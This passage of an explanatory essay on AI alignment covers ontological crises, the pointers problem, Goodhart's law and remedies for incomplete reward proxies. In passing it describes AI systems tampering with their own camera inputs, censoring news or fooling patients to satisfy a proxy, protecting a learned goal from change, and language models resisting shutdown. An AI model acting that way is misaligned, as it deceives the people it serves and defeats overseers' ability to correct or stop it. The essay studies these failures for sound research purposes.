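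De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and notes that it takes too much computation for large ontologies. A better search algorithm would reduce the computation, but it would not help the agent locate the socket.

### Concepts that survive a new theory

In the corridor, the agent's old predictions were wrong, but new theories in physics often leave everyday predictions unchanged, and most people's goals survive them. *Embedded Agency* (2019) attributes this to the level at which people define their values. Someone who values a chair can learn quantum mechanics and still value the chair, because they never defined it in terms of particles.

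Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove when a concept is certain to survive in this way. They consider an old model and a new one that make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. Each model has its own latent variables, which account for everything that connects the two parts, so once the values of a model's latents are fixed, learning about X₁ gives no further information about X₂. Their result establishes when someone using the old model can be sure that their latent is a function of the new model's latent, whatever the new one turns out to be.

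A new model's latent is guaranteed to determine the old latent exactly when each of the two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, determines the old latent by itself. To see why this condition is necessary, note that a new model can use X₁ itself as its latent, since X₁ trivially accounts for the connection between the parts. If the guarantee holds, the old latent must therefore be a function of X₁ alone and, by the same argument, a function of X₂ alone. Conversely, if each part determines the old latent, then the old latent is information the parts share. All shared information passes through the new model's latent, so that latent must determine the old one.

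Temperature approximately meets the condition in a gas at equilibrium. Any fairly large chunk of the gas gives almost the same estimate of the temperature, and given the temperature, the details of well-separated chunks are almost independent. This is encouraging for de Blanc's agent, which still has to control the temperature after it switches to a quantum model. If the gas is near equilibrium and the quantum model accounts for how the parts of the gas are connected, the model's latents must still approximately determine the temperature.

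But the theorem guarantees only that a translation exists. The agent still has to find it, which Wentworth and Lorell accept is hard. The theorem also requires the two models to agree about X₁ and X₂, so it doesn't apply to the corridor. After three steps right from the left end, the old model predicts that the agent will see the right end, while the new one predicts that it will see neither end.

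### Features that come apart

Stuart Armstrong, who has worked on AI safety at the University of Oxford, studies a broader version of the problem. In the podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* on AXRP, he uses "model splintering" for what happens when the features or concepts behind a goal break down in a new model, and "concept extrapolation" for extending the old concept to the new situation. Both terms cover everything from a change in physics to whether a repainted car is still a car.

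One of Armstrong's examples is the ideal gas law, which gives a pressure of 24.9 bar for one mole of any gas in a one-litre vessel at 300 kelvin. The van der Waals equation, which accounts for the size of the molecules and the attraction between them, gives about 24.6 bar for nitrogen and 22.4 bar for carbon dioxide. The single description "one mole of gas in one litre at 300 kelvin" in the first model therefore corresponds to several descriptions in the second, one for each gas.

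Splintering affects a goal when features that always occurred together stop occurring together. Armstrong describes an AI system whose training images show smiling people with the word "happy" written on them and unsmiling people with the word "sad". The system earns reward for the "happy" images. The expression and the word always agree, so the reward could refer to either. Then the system becomes able to change the text, and it encounters unsmiling faces labelled "happy".

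De Blanc's method would produce one translation of the goal. Armstrong instead wants the system to notice that features which used to occur together no longer do, and to generate several possible interpretations of the reward. In the corridor, it might list "two steps from the left end" and "one step from the right end" and then ask someone to make the choice that is implicit in φ.

A complete list of candidates could be very long. In another experiment, each image contains two zeros or two ones, with one digit above the other. People see two features, the upper digit and the lower digit, but each curve of each digit could also be used to classify the images. Armstrong found that unlabelled images can narrow the list. If they include many with a zero above a one, the useful distinction is between the upper and lower digits. If they combine the left half of one digit with the right half of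 another, different features matter. However, a system can't learn that two features are separable if they always appear together in the unlabelled images.

Some concepts have one clear successor and others have several. Armstrong thinks concepts in physics usually have only one, although temperature has at least two: the physicist's quantity, which relates energy to entropy, and how hot or cold people feel. A thermostat's owner probably cares more about how the room feels, which also depends on things like humidity and draughts.

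When several candidates remain, the system could pursue a cautious mixture of them, for instance by maximising the sum of their logarithms. With two candidates, an outcome that scores 5 on both would then beat one that scores 9 on one and 1 on the other, because log 5 + log 5 is greater than log 9 + log 1. Armstrong offers this as a placeholder and accepts that it doesn't work if the candidates are opposites.

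Daniel Filan, the podcast's host, objects that a system can always find opposite ways to extrapolate a goal. The Bitcoin blockchain, a public record of transactions, gets longer almost every day. A system could therefore extrapolate "keep my bank balance high" to "keep it high until the blockchain reaches a certain length, then keep it low". Every example so far fits both versions, but once the blockchain reaches that length, no outcome is good under both. Armstrong replies that a system should ignore such sudden reversals unless something in the person's behaviour points to one, just as scientists ignore the hypothesis that emeralds will turn blue next year.

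That is a good reply about the blockchain, but it depends on knowing which new features are irrelevant. Filan contrasts the blockchain's length with a change that switches off everyone's consciousness, which would obviously matter. Armstrong concedes that human judgement distinguishes the two. A system that encounters a feature nobody has thought about can't rely on that judgement unless it asks, and even then people may not understand the feature well enough to answer.

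Armstrong has also written a mathematical version, in which a model consists of features and a probability distribution over their values. This version can describe almost any change of ontology, but it is so general that it is easy to construct worlds where extrapolation succeeds and worlds where it fails. Armstrong therefore thinks that how hard it is to extrapolate human values is more an experimental question than a theoretical one.

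### An agent that cannot change its mind about atoms

A common objection is that many of the agents in these thought experiments would never have an ontological crisis. Suppose an agent's utility function and its prior (its starting hypotheses and their probabilities) are written in the same ontology. Like any Bayesian learner with a fixed list of possibilities, the agent never abandons that ontology, so its goal never needs translating.

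Arbital describes an agent like this, called AIXI-atomic, which can consider only universes made of classical atoms. When it sees the results of quantum experiments, it looks for the simplest atomic universe that would produce them. It concludes that it is probably in a universe containing an enormous computer made of classical atoms, which simulates quantum physics and controls the picture from the agent's webcam. It then tries to maximise the amount of diamond in the universe outside the simulation. Arbital says it isn't obvious how such an agent would behave, but there is no reason to expect it to make diamonds in our universe.

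The objection is right that this agent has no ontological crisis, because its utility function applies as written to every hypothesis it can consider. But the function no longer has anything to do with what the programmers wanted. The fault was in the original ontology, and it is permanent because the agent cannot replace that ontology.

A commenter on Arbital's entry calls the problem an artefact of the toy example, which defines diamond directly in terms of an AI system's hard-coded ontology. The commenter considers that approach a dead end and argues that a practical system would have to learn what words refer to from its perceptions. The process that taught it the meaning of "programmer" could then keep working as its model of physics changed, and its beliefs about what the word refers to would probably adjust automatically.

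This seems a strong argument against treating AIXI-atomic as a forecast. The problem remains, though, because an agent can meet a goal tied to its perceptions by tampering with its inputs. If AIXI's goal is to see pictures of diamonds, it can take control of its webcam and show itself pictures. De Blanc accepts that an agent that cares only about its inputs avoids ontological crises, because the set of possible inputs doesn't change when its model does. He rejects this solution because the inputs are only a proxy. The commenter also grants that getting agents to care about things in the real world is a real problem.

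One proposal in Arbital's entry is to define diamonds as whatever causes pictures of diamonds. The agent's models would then have to represent causes explicitly, and the agent would need a way to pick the right cause, since the camera also helps cause the picture. Armstrong is hopeful about a similar case, in which an AI system trains on videos of happy people. "Make videos like these" will always fit the data best, but Armstrong conjectures that "make real people happy" will be one of the next simplest explanations, and much simpler than anything involving stock prices or the moons of Jupiter.

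### Do learned networks face the same problem?

A large neural network learns its concepts and goals from data, often at the same time, rather than starting with a handwritten ontology. There may therefore be no moment when it swaps one complete model for another.

The agent probably has a model that can change. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that an agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned how its environment behaves, well enough that someone could recover the environment's dynamics from the agent's policy. The proof assumes a fixed set of states, though, so it doesn't address what happens when the agent starts to describe the world in different terms.

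Other researchers are building agents that deliberately revise their ontologies. In *What Is Worth Representing?* (2026), an agent decides which concepts to add to its model of a task and which to keep in a library for later. A model's score is the list of goals, from a fixed set, that the agent achieves when it plans with that model. The agent can rewrite its ontology without changing what counts as success, because the test of success is in the environment. This avoids an ontological crisis only as long as something outside the agent can check the goal, and that check has its own ontology.

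A model that predicts more accurately can also serve a goal less well. *AnyGoal* (2026) compares end-to-end world models, which learn their own description of a scene, with models that receive the true state directly. In one test, the researchers changed the goals in a simple two-room environment but not its appearance. Both kinds of model predicted the results of actions more accurately than before, but planning got worse for the end-to-end models and stayed stable for the others. The paper suggests that the learned descriptions distort differences that matter for the task, and its plots show that different models can arrange the same positions in very different ways. This is only indirect evidence about ontological crises, because the goals changed and the networks did not revise their concepts mid-task, but it shows that accurate prediction does not guarantee that a network's concepts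 are good for pursuing a goal.

*The syntax and semantics of goals* discusses "value equivalent" models, which get many details wrong but still support effective planning. For example, a driver can find a good route with a mental map that omits most of the town. If networks learn models like this, much of their ontology could change without affecting their goals, as long as the parts relevant to planning stay the same.

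*A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (2022), by the alignment researcher Alex Turner, describes in detail a hypothetical training process in which that might happen. A network first learns about the world from large amounts of data and forms a concept of diamond much like a person's. Trainers then reward it for approaching diamonds and penalise it for approaching other objects put in their place. Training strengthens whatever led to the rewarded action, which Turner hopes is something like "if a diamond is nearby, approach it".

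As training continues, the network learns more advanced concepts, some perhaps alien to people. But the old concept of diamond is already guiding its decisions, so each new reward strengthens that concept and makes another less likely to replace it. Once the network understands its own training, it also has a reason to protect the concept, because a version of itself that cared less about diamonds would make fewer of them.

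In this story, the network steers towards typical examples of diamond, so it can make many ordinary diamonds without an exact definition that settles whether carbon-14 counts. Turner isn't trying to build a maximiser, which would have more reason to search for unusual cases that the concept rates highly. The story depends on the network learning the right concept early, and Turner acknowledges that it might learn to approach gems or shiny objects instead.

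Turner lists "catastrophic ontological shift" among the open questions. Suppose the network believes it is a robot with a body, and it values being near diamonds. Then it discovers it is running on many computers in a server farm. In its old model, "near me" meant near the robot's body, where it thought its mind was too. In the new model, the body and the mind are in different places, and training never gave the network a reason to prefer diamonds near one to diamonds near the other.

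## Whether the target exists outside a person's model of the world

Turner's robot can't look up which diamonds count as "near me", because the phrase made sense only in a model that turned out to be wrong. People may be in a similar position, because their wishes also depend on their models of the world. The owner of a vase cares about the vase, and "vase" is a term in the owner's model. Yet the claim that a proxy diverges from a target assumes that the target U gives every possible world w a value that could in principle be compared with the proxy's, and nobody's wishes come in that form.

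### Values as functions of latent variables

In *The Pointers Problem*, John Wentworth (2020) builds an argument from this difficulty, starting from the premise that people care about the world and not about their estimates of it. Someone may hope that a friend who went missing ten years ago is living happily. A forged letter from the friend would not fulfill that hope, even if it convinced them.

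People also care about things they will never observe, such as the happiness of strangers in other countries. Observing those strangers more closely would not always reveal whether they are happy, because a smile can hide misery. A complete record of every atom would not be the right kind of information by itself either, because people don't care directly about molecules. They valued trees and each other long before anyone had heard of quantum fields.

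Wentworth concludes that people mostly value latent variables, which a model infers from data and never observes directly. Even a tree is a latent variable, since the eyes receive only light and the brain infers the tree. The argument also assumes that some of these variables may correspond to nothing in the world; for example, someone might value the happiness of ghosts.

A person's model contains observations X and latent variables Z, and their utility is u(Z). They act on their best estimate of u(Z) given X, but they want u(Z) itself to be high. A target over worlds also needs a map z from each world w to the person's latent variables, so that U(w) = u(z(w)). Wentworth's pointers problem is to define what it means for something in the world or in another model to correspond to the person's variables, and to find what does, if anything.

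The person doesn't need to calculate u in full. A commuter choosing between two trains doesn't need to add up the happiness of eight billion people, because the choice affects almost none of them. This is how someone can value the happiness of people they have never thought about. It also means their choices give no evidence of how much they value people whom those choices don't affect.

An AI system built to help this person can plan with the person's model, where u is defined but the predictions may be poor, or with its own, better model, where u may be undefined because the variables in Z are missing. De Blanc's translation method addresses the same gap between models for a single agent that has changed its own model. Designers can choose the AI system's model, but they have to take the person's model as it is.

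### Ranking worlds from pictures

In Wentworth's main example, an AI system learns what someone wants by showing them pictures of possible worlds and asking them to rank the worlds. In some of these worlds, a genocide is taking place in an obscure country. The person usually doesn't notice, because few of the pictures show it. When the pictures include a news photograph of mass graves, they rank that world low. The system may then learn that they prefer genocides to stay out of the news.

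Suppose the person ranks 1,000 worlds from pictures. A genocide happens in 500 of them, but the pictures show it in only 50. The person marks down those 50 worlds and treats the other 450 like the peaceful ones. The rankings perfectly fit the goal "no mass graves in the news", which a system could achieve by censoring the news.

The person here makes the same kind of mistake as an evaluator who sees only part of the state. Wentworth points out that calling it a mistake assumes a solution to the pointers problem, because an estimate can be wrong only if there is a real value to compare it with. Few people would doubt that such a value exists for genocide, but it is much less clear what an estimate of the happiness of ghosts could get wrong.

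The system could instead describe its possible actions and ask the person to rank them. The person would then have to predict what each action leads to, using a model that may be inaccurate. Some actions may not fit into the model at all. For example, a medieval farmer could not sensibly rank proposals for genetic engineering.

### Curing depression without a variable for it

Abram Demski, whose earlier posts named the pointers problem, separates several related problems in *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* (2021). People can't evaluate options thoroughly, so a designer has to define what it would mean for the same people to evaluate them more thoroughly. Designers can't write out all human values, so they need a short instruction that leads a system to learn them. A person's behaviour is compatible with many sets of values. A system still unsure of people's values may have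 an incentive to change them into ones that are easier to satisfy. Finally, even an exact copy of someone's values is little use to a system that describes the world in other terms. Demski calls this last problem "ontology mismatch" and considers it Wentworth's main subject.

Demski's example is depression. People talk about it as a single hidden condition that causes various symptoms, but many psychologists think it is a set of symptoms that reinforce one another. Assuming a hidden condition is convenient whether or not one exists. With five yes-or-no symptoms, a full table of how often each combination occurs needs 31 numbers. A model with one hidden variable, "depressed", needs only 11: one for how common depression is, and two for each symptom. The smaller model is useful to a brain with limited capacity, and a person who thinks with it may come to care about the hidden variable and want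 to eliminate depression.

Suppose an AI system models all the links between the symptoms of depression but has no variable for depression itself. That model should make it better at helping patients, but the goal "eliminate depression" refers to nothing in it. If the system uses the patients' cruder model instead, it will treat them less well. If it tries to make them believe that depression is cured, it will do something they don't want.

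Wentworth's approach, as Demski describes it, is to translate between the two ontologies as faithfully as possible. Demski thinks this is close but not quite right, because there may be no good translation. In that case, the system should fail gracefully instead of using the best translation available.

Demski suggests starting from the patient's point of view. A patient might trust a psychiatrist with an acclaimed new theory of depression to judge how depressed they are, even if the patient can't follow the theory and is a worse judge than the psychiatrist. Similarly, an AI system could use whatever model people believe tracks the things they care about. People must expect the system's estimates to correlate with the true value of the hidden variable. A correlation with their own estimates would not be enough, since the system could raise it by fooling them.

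In a comment on Wentworth's post, Demski adds that people revise their ontologies all the time, and that a system should learn which ways of revising them people would endorse, instead of following a general rule that designers impose for matching one model to another. The proposal seems promising for depression, since patients have some idea of what a better theory would do for them. It gives less guidance when people have no settled view about how to revise a belief.

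### Learning that there are no ghosts

Wentworth's example of ghosts may seem harmless, because if there are no ghosts, nobody has to make them happy. Demski therefore describes someone who tries to please the ghosts of their ancestors, and whose reasons for being honest, working hard and not murdering relatives all refer to those ghosts. When this person learns that ghosts don't exist, they learn that all of those reasons refer to something that isn't real.

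This might still be an easy case if the person's mind already determines how they would adjust, because a system good enough at inferring values could predict the adjustment and act on it. Demski therefore adds that the person would not trust their own first reaction and would want to think carefully about what good reasoning looks like in a world without ghosts.

Demski lists three possible reactions, and a different proxy would be correct under each.

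| Reaction | What a correct proxy would reward | An ontology with no term for honesty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Drop the explanations but keep the values | Honesty, diligence, family, pleasure and beauty | Is incomplete |
| Drop every value that ghosts explained | Mainly pleasure and beauty | Leaves out little or nothing that matters |
| Keep some of those values and drop others | Whatever survives the person's reflection | May or may not be incomplete |

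Suppose two worlds without ghosts are identical except that people lie more in one. After the first reaction, the person judges the world with more lying to be worse, so an ontology that describes both worlds identically is incomplete. After the second reaction, the person sees little difference between the worlds, so the same ontology is nearly adequate. Whether an ontology is incomplete can therefore depend on how someone revises their beliefs, as well as on the ontology and the world.

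The first reaction also shows how a proxy can fail even when it copies someone's stated values exactly. If the proxy rewards only "the ghosts are happy", honesty counts only because ghosts are supposed to like it. Once the system's model contains no ghosts, the proxy gives honesty no weight, although the person still values it.

The third reaction is the hardest for a designer. The person might try to work out which values they would have developed anyway and which ones the belief in ghosts distorted. Nobody can write down the result until the person has done this thinking, so a correct proxy written today would have to refer to the conclusions of a later inquiry, and someone would have to specify how that inquiry should go.

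Few people have values that depend so heavily on one belief. Someone who loses a religious faith usually still loves their children, so most of the target would probably survive most discoveries. But milder cases are common. For example, someone who learns that depression is a cluster of symptoms has to decide whether a treatment that removes four out of five symptoms has removed most of what they minded.

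### A definite target that is hard to point to

One view is that each person has a definite target, and the difficulty is pointing an AI system at it. *The Pointers Problem* leans toward this view, since it locates the conceptual difficulty in the pointers rather than the values. However, Wentworth also doubts that u always has a true value, because some of its inputs may not correspond to anything physical.

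*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2023) argues that human values have a "generative rational structure", so a system can infer some values from others as well as from behaviour. If so, a limited sample of someone's values could determine many of the rest. For example, someone who wants to stay healthy and learns that mould is harmful will probably want a dry bathroom, even if they have never had to choose one. This kind of inference seems to work best for things people want as a means to something else. It is less clear how a system could infer what they value for its own sake.

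A result by Stuart Armstrong, which Demski discusses, shows that behaviour alone can't determine what a person wants. A person who always chooses the best option according to u acts exactly like one who always chooses the worst option according to −u, so no record of their choices could tell them apart. Armstrong also showed that preferring simpler explanations doesn't remove the ambiguity. People often do identify what others want, so he concludes that they use extra assumptions, which an AI system would also need.

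Someone who believes in a definite target can accept all this. Armstrong's result limits what observers can learn from behaviour, but a fact can exist even when there is too little evidence to identify it. On this view, the claim that the proxy diverges from the target is literally true or false in every world, and any divergence has a definite size even if nobody can measure it.

The problem with the view is that it requires an answer in every case. Before the believer in ghosts has even thought about a world without ghosts, there would have to be a fact about how much they value honesty in that world. If two equally careful ways of thinking would lead them to different conclusions, it is hard to see what could determine the answer.

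### Steiner's case against true values

Charlie Steiner, in the sequence of posts *Reducing Goodhart*, denies that people have a unique set of true values from which a proxy could diverge. Nobody can infer what a physical system, such as a person, wants without first choosing a model of it and its surroundings, and different models give different answers. Steiner argues that even someone who knew the exact state of a person's brain could reasonably draw more than one conclusion about what the person wants, and that several of these conclusions can be acceptable descriptions of the person at once.

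Suppose the owner of a chipped vase dusts it every week. In one model, the owner does this because they like how the vase looks; in another, because they value this particular object, which belonged to their grandmother. A robot that breaks the vase scores badly under both models. But if the robot could replace the vase with a copy identical except for the missing chip, the replacement might score 5 under the first model and −15 under the second. If the owner has never considered such a replacement, then on Steiner's view there may be no fact about them that determines which number is right.

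*Goodhart: Endgame*, the last post in the sequence, contrasts two ways of understanding Goodhart's law. In "Absolute Goodhart", people have true values, and strongly optimising even a very good proxy leads to states where the proxy and those values diverge. This makes value learning look almost hopeless, since a system has to learn the true values exactly. In "Relative Goodhart", there are only different sets of inferred values, which optimisation can cause to diverge. "The proxy diverges from the target" then means that one model of what someone wants diverges from other reasonable models.

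The two views agree on easy cases. Steiner observes that in most familiar examples of Goodhart's law, people were wrong about what the proxy would lead to, and that assuming true values exist works well for these examples. The robot that breaks the vase to save time is one of them.

The theorems about omitted attributes also largely hold. The proof of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's Theorem 1 does not use U, so the robot drives unmentioned attributes to their minimum whatever the right account of people's values is. If community well-being has value in every reasonable model, its disappearance is a loss in all of them, although the size of the loss may differ. With the replaced vase, whether there is a loss at all depends on the model.

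Relative Goodhart also draws attention to different failures. A system might model people in a way they would object to, resolve disagreements between models in a way they would dislike, or push the world into a state where it no longer makes sense to describe people as having preferences. Steiner thinks it is bad for the notion of human preferences to break down like this, and doesn't expect such states to contain a wonderful outcome that people are merely unable to appreciate.

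The view needs some way to decide which models are reasonable. If a person's behaviour maximises u, then a model in which they value −u and always choose the worst option also fits that behaviour perfectly. If that model counted as reasonable, the reasonable models would give conflicting answers about almost everything. Steiner answers that people also have preferences about how others should model them, and that a system should learn these too. This is circular, since the system must already interpret people to learn how they want to be interpreted. Steiner accepts the circularity, but it means that the outcome may depend on how the system interprets people at the start. Steiner lists how simple that starting point can be as an unsolved problem.

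The same list also includes the problem of how an AI system can represent human preferences so that it can compare them across ontologies. Giving up the idea of true values therefore doesn't remove Wentworth's problem. A system that uses several models of the vase's owner still has to connect "vase" in each of them to something in its own model.

A commenter on *Goodhart: Endgame* agrees that situations chosen to produce extreme evaluations are a problem, but points out that every available option may be unfamiliar, especially if AI systems are inventing new technologies. In that case a system can't limit itself to situations where all reasonable models agree.

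### Natural latents

According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, different learners in the same world converge on many of the same concepts. If this is right, an AI system will often already have a variable for vases, and the designer only has to identify it. Wentworth gives the example of trees, a pattern that recurs in many places. Even an alien with a very different model of the world could notice that examining one tree gives information about others.

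Wentworth and Lorell cite several signs of convergence. Babies can learn a word from a few examples, so they must have narrowed down the possible meanings before they hear it. Researchers have found many recognisable concepts inside neural networks, and engineers have successfully combined parts of different networks.

They call a latent variable natural if it accounts for everything that connects two observations, X₁ and X₂ (mediation), and each observation alone determines it (redundancy). The temperature of a gas at equilibrium approximately meets both conditions. Real concepts meet them only roughly, so the translation theorem allows for errors, measured in bits (a fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty). If one latent satisfies mediation with an error of ε₁ and another satisfies redundancy with an error of ε₂, then knowing the first leaves at most ε₁ + 2ε₂ bits of uncertainty about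 the second.

In the paper's worked example, Carol flips a coin 1,000 times and notes which side came up more often, then repeats this with another 1,000 flips. The coin has an unknown bias, equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Once the bias is known, the two batches are independent, so ε₁ is zero. Either batch nearly always shows which side was more common in the other. The exceptions are nearly fair coins, which leave an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits. The theorem therefore guarantees that someone who knows the exact bias can say which side was more common with at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty. Carol's crude concept, "mostly heads" or "mostly tails", translates well into the terms of someone who thinks in exact biases.

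The same reasoning applies to the vase. If photographs from two angles each show whether it is whole, then any model that captures everything the photographs have in common must contain that information, even if it has no word for vases. The two models need to make the same predictions only about these photographs and may differ on much else. But no observation determines whether the ancestors' ghosts are happy, so the theorem guarantees nothing about them. A stranger's happiness probably falls between these two cases. One smile does not determine it, but a year of their diary and a year of their behaviour might each nearly do so.

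Natural latents don't always exist. An exact one is a quantity that can be calculated from each of two observations alone and that, once known, leaves them independent. The heights of a parent and child, for example, are related, but no quantity that can be calculated exactly from each height alone accounts for the relation.

The theorem also doesn't show that learners will adopt natural latents when they exist. Wentworth and Lorell give two informal reasons to expect this. A natural latent contains only what is needed to connect the two observations, which suits a learner with limited capacity. The learner can also recover it from either observation, which helps when the other is missing.

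Researchers can more easily test for a looser version of the concept, called a stochastic natural latent. This is a variable related to X₁ and X₂ so that knowing any one of the three makes the other two independent. In 2025, Wentworth and Lorell posted an attempted proof, *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, that whenever an approximate stochastic natural latent exists, an approximate version of the stricter, deterministic kind does too. They later reported that the proof had a fatal flaw.

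Lorell proved the result in August 2026 with the help of AI models, and a computer checked the proof. The stricter latent's total error is at most 1,771 times that of the looser one, and later versions of the proof reduced the factor to 96. That factor is still large enough that a looser latent with a total error of 0.01 bits only guarantees a stricter one with an error of at most 0.96 bits. This barely constrains the error for a yes-or-no concept, which carries at most 1 bit of information.

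### Do neural networks converge on the same concepts?

The best-known evidence of convergence comes from *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024), which found that as vision models and language models get larger, they measure the distance between items in increasingly similar ways. The paper proposes that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality.

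A simple test of this gives a vision model, say, 1,000 pictures and a language model their captions. For each item, a researcher lists the ten others that each model places nearest to it and counts how many appear on both lists. Chance alone would produce an overlap of about 1%. This measure is local because it considers only close neighbours. A global measure compares the overall arrangement, including the distances between dissimilar items such as weddings and harbours.

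*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) challenged the evidence for global convergence. Larger models can get higher similarity scores for reasons unrelated to shared concepts, partly because researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs of layers, and two 24-layer networks have 576. If the scores were independent, normally distributed noise, the best of 144 would be about 2.6 standard deviations above the average, and the best of 576 about 3.1.

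To correct for such effects, Gröger and colleagues (*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, 2026) shuffled the items so that they no longer matched and checked how far the real scores exceeded the shuffled ones. After this correction, the upward trend with model size largely disappeared from three global measures but remained clear in three measures based on neighbours. Larger models were more alike in which items they represented as neighbours, but not in the distances between those neighbours.

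Global convergence may still be real. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows that the correction can itself remove the global trend when applied to the best match over layers, and it treats the question as open. The growing agreement about neighbours is therefore better supported than global convergence.

*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects to inferring a single underlying reality from the convergence of networks' representations. Networks might converge because they have learned the same spurious correlations. For example, if most photographs of cows show them in fields, two networks might both group cows with fields without having a separate concept of a cow. The paper suggests strengthening the hypothesis by examining how networks use their representations in tasks.

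Agreement about neighbours is encouraging because if a person and an AI system agree about which objects are most like a given vase, a few examples may be enough to pick out vases. But the studies compare networks with each other, so they provide only indirect evidence about people, and many networks learn from pictures and text that people made. The scores also average over ordinary items, while a strong optimiser may create unusual ones, such as a broken vase glued back together.

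If the natural abstraction hypothesis is right about a concept, whether the proxy diverges from the target can be a factual question that any capable learner could answer. For example, the system's model may correctly represent the vase as broken while the proxy still gives the room the maximum score. A designer could repair this proxy by making the reward depend on the system's variable for the vase. However, the hypothesis doesn't determine how much the owner cares about the vase compared with a tidy room.

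## Ways to limit the damage of an incomplete proxy

A designer can add the vase to the reward only after someone notices that it is missing. Researchers have proposed ways to limit the harm before then, mostly by restricting what a system may change or by making it cautious about its own reward. The hardest case for these remedies is when nobody can name the missing variable.

### Holding everything else still

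By Theorem 1, a robot that maximises an incomplete proxy drives the unmentioned attributes to their minimum. The most direct remedy Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider is to require the robot to keep every unmentioned attribute at its starting value. The proxy is then U with those starting values filled in, so it equals U in every state the robot can reach, and any gain in the proxy is an equal gain in U (Proposition 2).

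In the recommender example, diversity and community well-being would both stay at 6 and use 72 of the 100 units of budget. Revenue and engagement quality would share the other 28, so each could rise from 3 to 3.74. U would rise from 18 to 19.48 and stay there, whereas it would end at 14.14 if the system could cut diversity and community well-being. The restriction keeps U slightly below its maximum of 20.

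An impact limit can protect an attribute that the designer has never thought of. Suppose that attribute is community well-being, and a general limit on change happens to hold it at 6. The system divides the remaining 64 units among the three attributes the designer knows about, which end at 4.62 each. U reaches 19.86, compared with 17.32 without the limit.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell accept that writing such a limit is the hard part, because the set of things to leave alone is large and unknown. Some researchers try to penalise changes to the world as a whole. In 2017, for example, Armstrong and Levinstein proposed comparing the world with how it would have been if the AI system had never existed. Any such penalty has to measure change within some description of the world. If that description contains only "tidy" and "untidy", breaking the vase does not count as a change.

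A penalty for changing the environment can use a much broader description of it than the reward does, because the designer doesn't have to decide which parts of the description are good. The description could include every pixel from the robot's camera, and breaking a vase would change many of them. Cleaning the floor would too, so a penalty that treats all changes alike also discourages cleaning.

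### Revising the proxy as the system works

Designers usually revise a reward after writing it. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's interactive version of the model, a person checks the state of the world at regular intervals and either keeps the proxy, replaces it or switches the robot off.

Without further assumptions, periodic reviews do not help. A robot could raise revenue by a tiny amount ε per hour while lowering well-being by 1/ε per hour. The proxy would rise, but however short the time between reviews, the person's utility U would fall if ε were small enough. The most the person can guarantee is therefore a gain of zero, by switching the robot off at once (Proposition 3).

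Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider this too pessimistic, because a real recommender would cut diversity only to gain something else. They therefore assume an "efficient" robot, which never moves to a state if it could reach another with at least as high a proxy value by changing some attribute less and no attribute more.

If the robot is efficient, the person can choose attributes for the proxy by their sensitivity. The sensitivity of attribute i is the extra utility per unit of budget spent on it, (∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ). Theorem 3 concerns a proxy made up of the J attributes that currently have the highest sensitivities, all strictly higher than the rest. Near the current state, any efficient increase in this proxy also increases U, because the robot moves budget from attributes where it adds less utility to attributes where it adds more.

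At the start of the recommender example, revenue and engagement quality have the highest sensitivities, so the designer's original proxy was the right one then. It did harm later because nobody revised it. By Proposition 4, revision keeps U rising as long as the robot changes the world too slowly to leave the safe neighbourhood before the next review.

Progress can still stop early. Suppose the proxy can include at most two attributes, and revenue, engagement quality and diversity are all at 4 while well-being is at 7.21. The first three have equal sensitivities, so if the proxy includes two of them, the robot may increase those two by reducing the third, which is worth just as much. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell solve this by combining the two remedies: the proxy includes the most sensitive attribute and the least sensitive one, and the robot holds all other attributes fixed.

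| Attributes in the proxy | Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | U |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None yet | 4 | 4 | 4 | 7.21 | 19.21 |
| Revenue and well-being | 5.83 | 4 | 4 | 5.83 | 19.66 |
| Engagement quality and well-being | 5.83 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 19.83 |
| Revenue and diversity | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |

Proposition 5 shows that this procedure converges to the best feasible state, given compactness and some conditions on the curvature of U and C. But someone has to rank every attribute by sensitivity at each review, and a designer who doesn't know about community well-being can't put it in the proxy or tell the robot to hold it fixed.

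### Stopping when things get worse

Neth objects more broadly that calculating sensitivities to revise a proxy requires measuring every feature and U itself, and people use proxies because they can't do that. Holding unmeasured features constant seems just as hard. Using several proxies at once may help, but they can all omit the same feature.

Neth suggests a weaker rule, called "chill optimization". People build the best proxy they can, let the system maximise it, and stop if they notice things getting worse, then look for a better proxy and start again. They only need to know whether U is rising or falling. In the recommender example, someone who stopped at the first sign of decline would end with U close to 20.

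This rule does not require anyone to name what is missing. Users may sense that a platform has become unpleasant long before they can explain what it lost. But they have to notice the decline early enough. If the decline in the recommender example became visible only when the proxy reached 13.36, U would already be back at its starting value of 18. With the vase robot, the first sign of trouble is a broken vase, so the rule can only prevent later breakages.

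Neth acknowledges that the effects of a bad proxy may be delayed, and that U may fall for unrelated reasons, such as a natural disaster, which might lead people to stop a system that is helping. The system must also let people switch it off, and Neth cites some evidence that language models resist this, although some of this resistance may be role-play. Neth still thinks that building systems that accept shutdown is probably easier than finding the best proxy for every state. Goldilocks' Law offers the rule some support but doesn't identify the stopping point.

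Neth defines "ideal proxy loss" as the best attainable U minus the U that results from maximising the proxy. People should find and maximise U instead of using the proxy if the burden of doing so is smaller than this loss. For the proxy of revenue and engagement quality, the loss is 20 − 14.14 = 5.86. For a designer who knows about every attribute except well-being, the real loss is 2.68, but the designer would calculate it as zero because they think their proxy is U.

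One reply to Neth is that nobody needs to write down a utility function, because standard theorems in decision theory show that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain axioms acts as if they were maximising one. Neth answers that the axioms require only that preferences be coherent, and an AI system with perfectly coherent preferences could still kill everyone.

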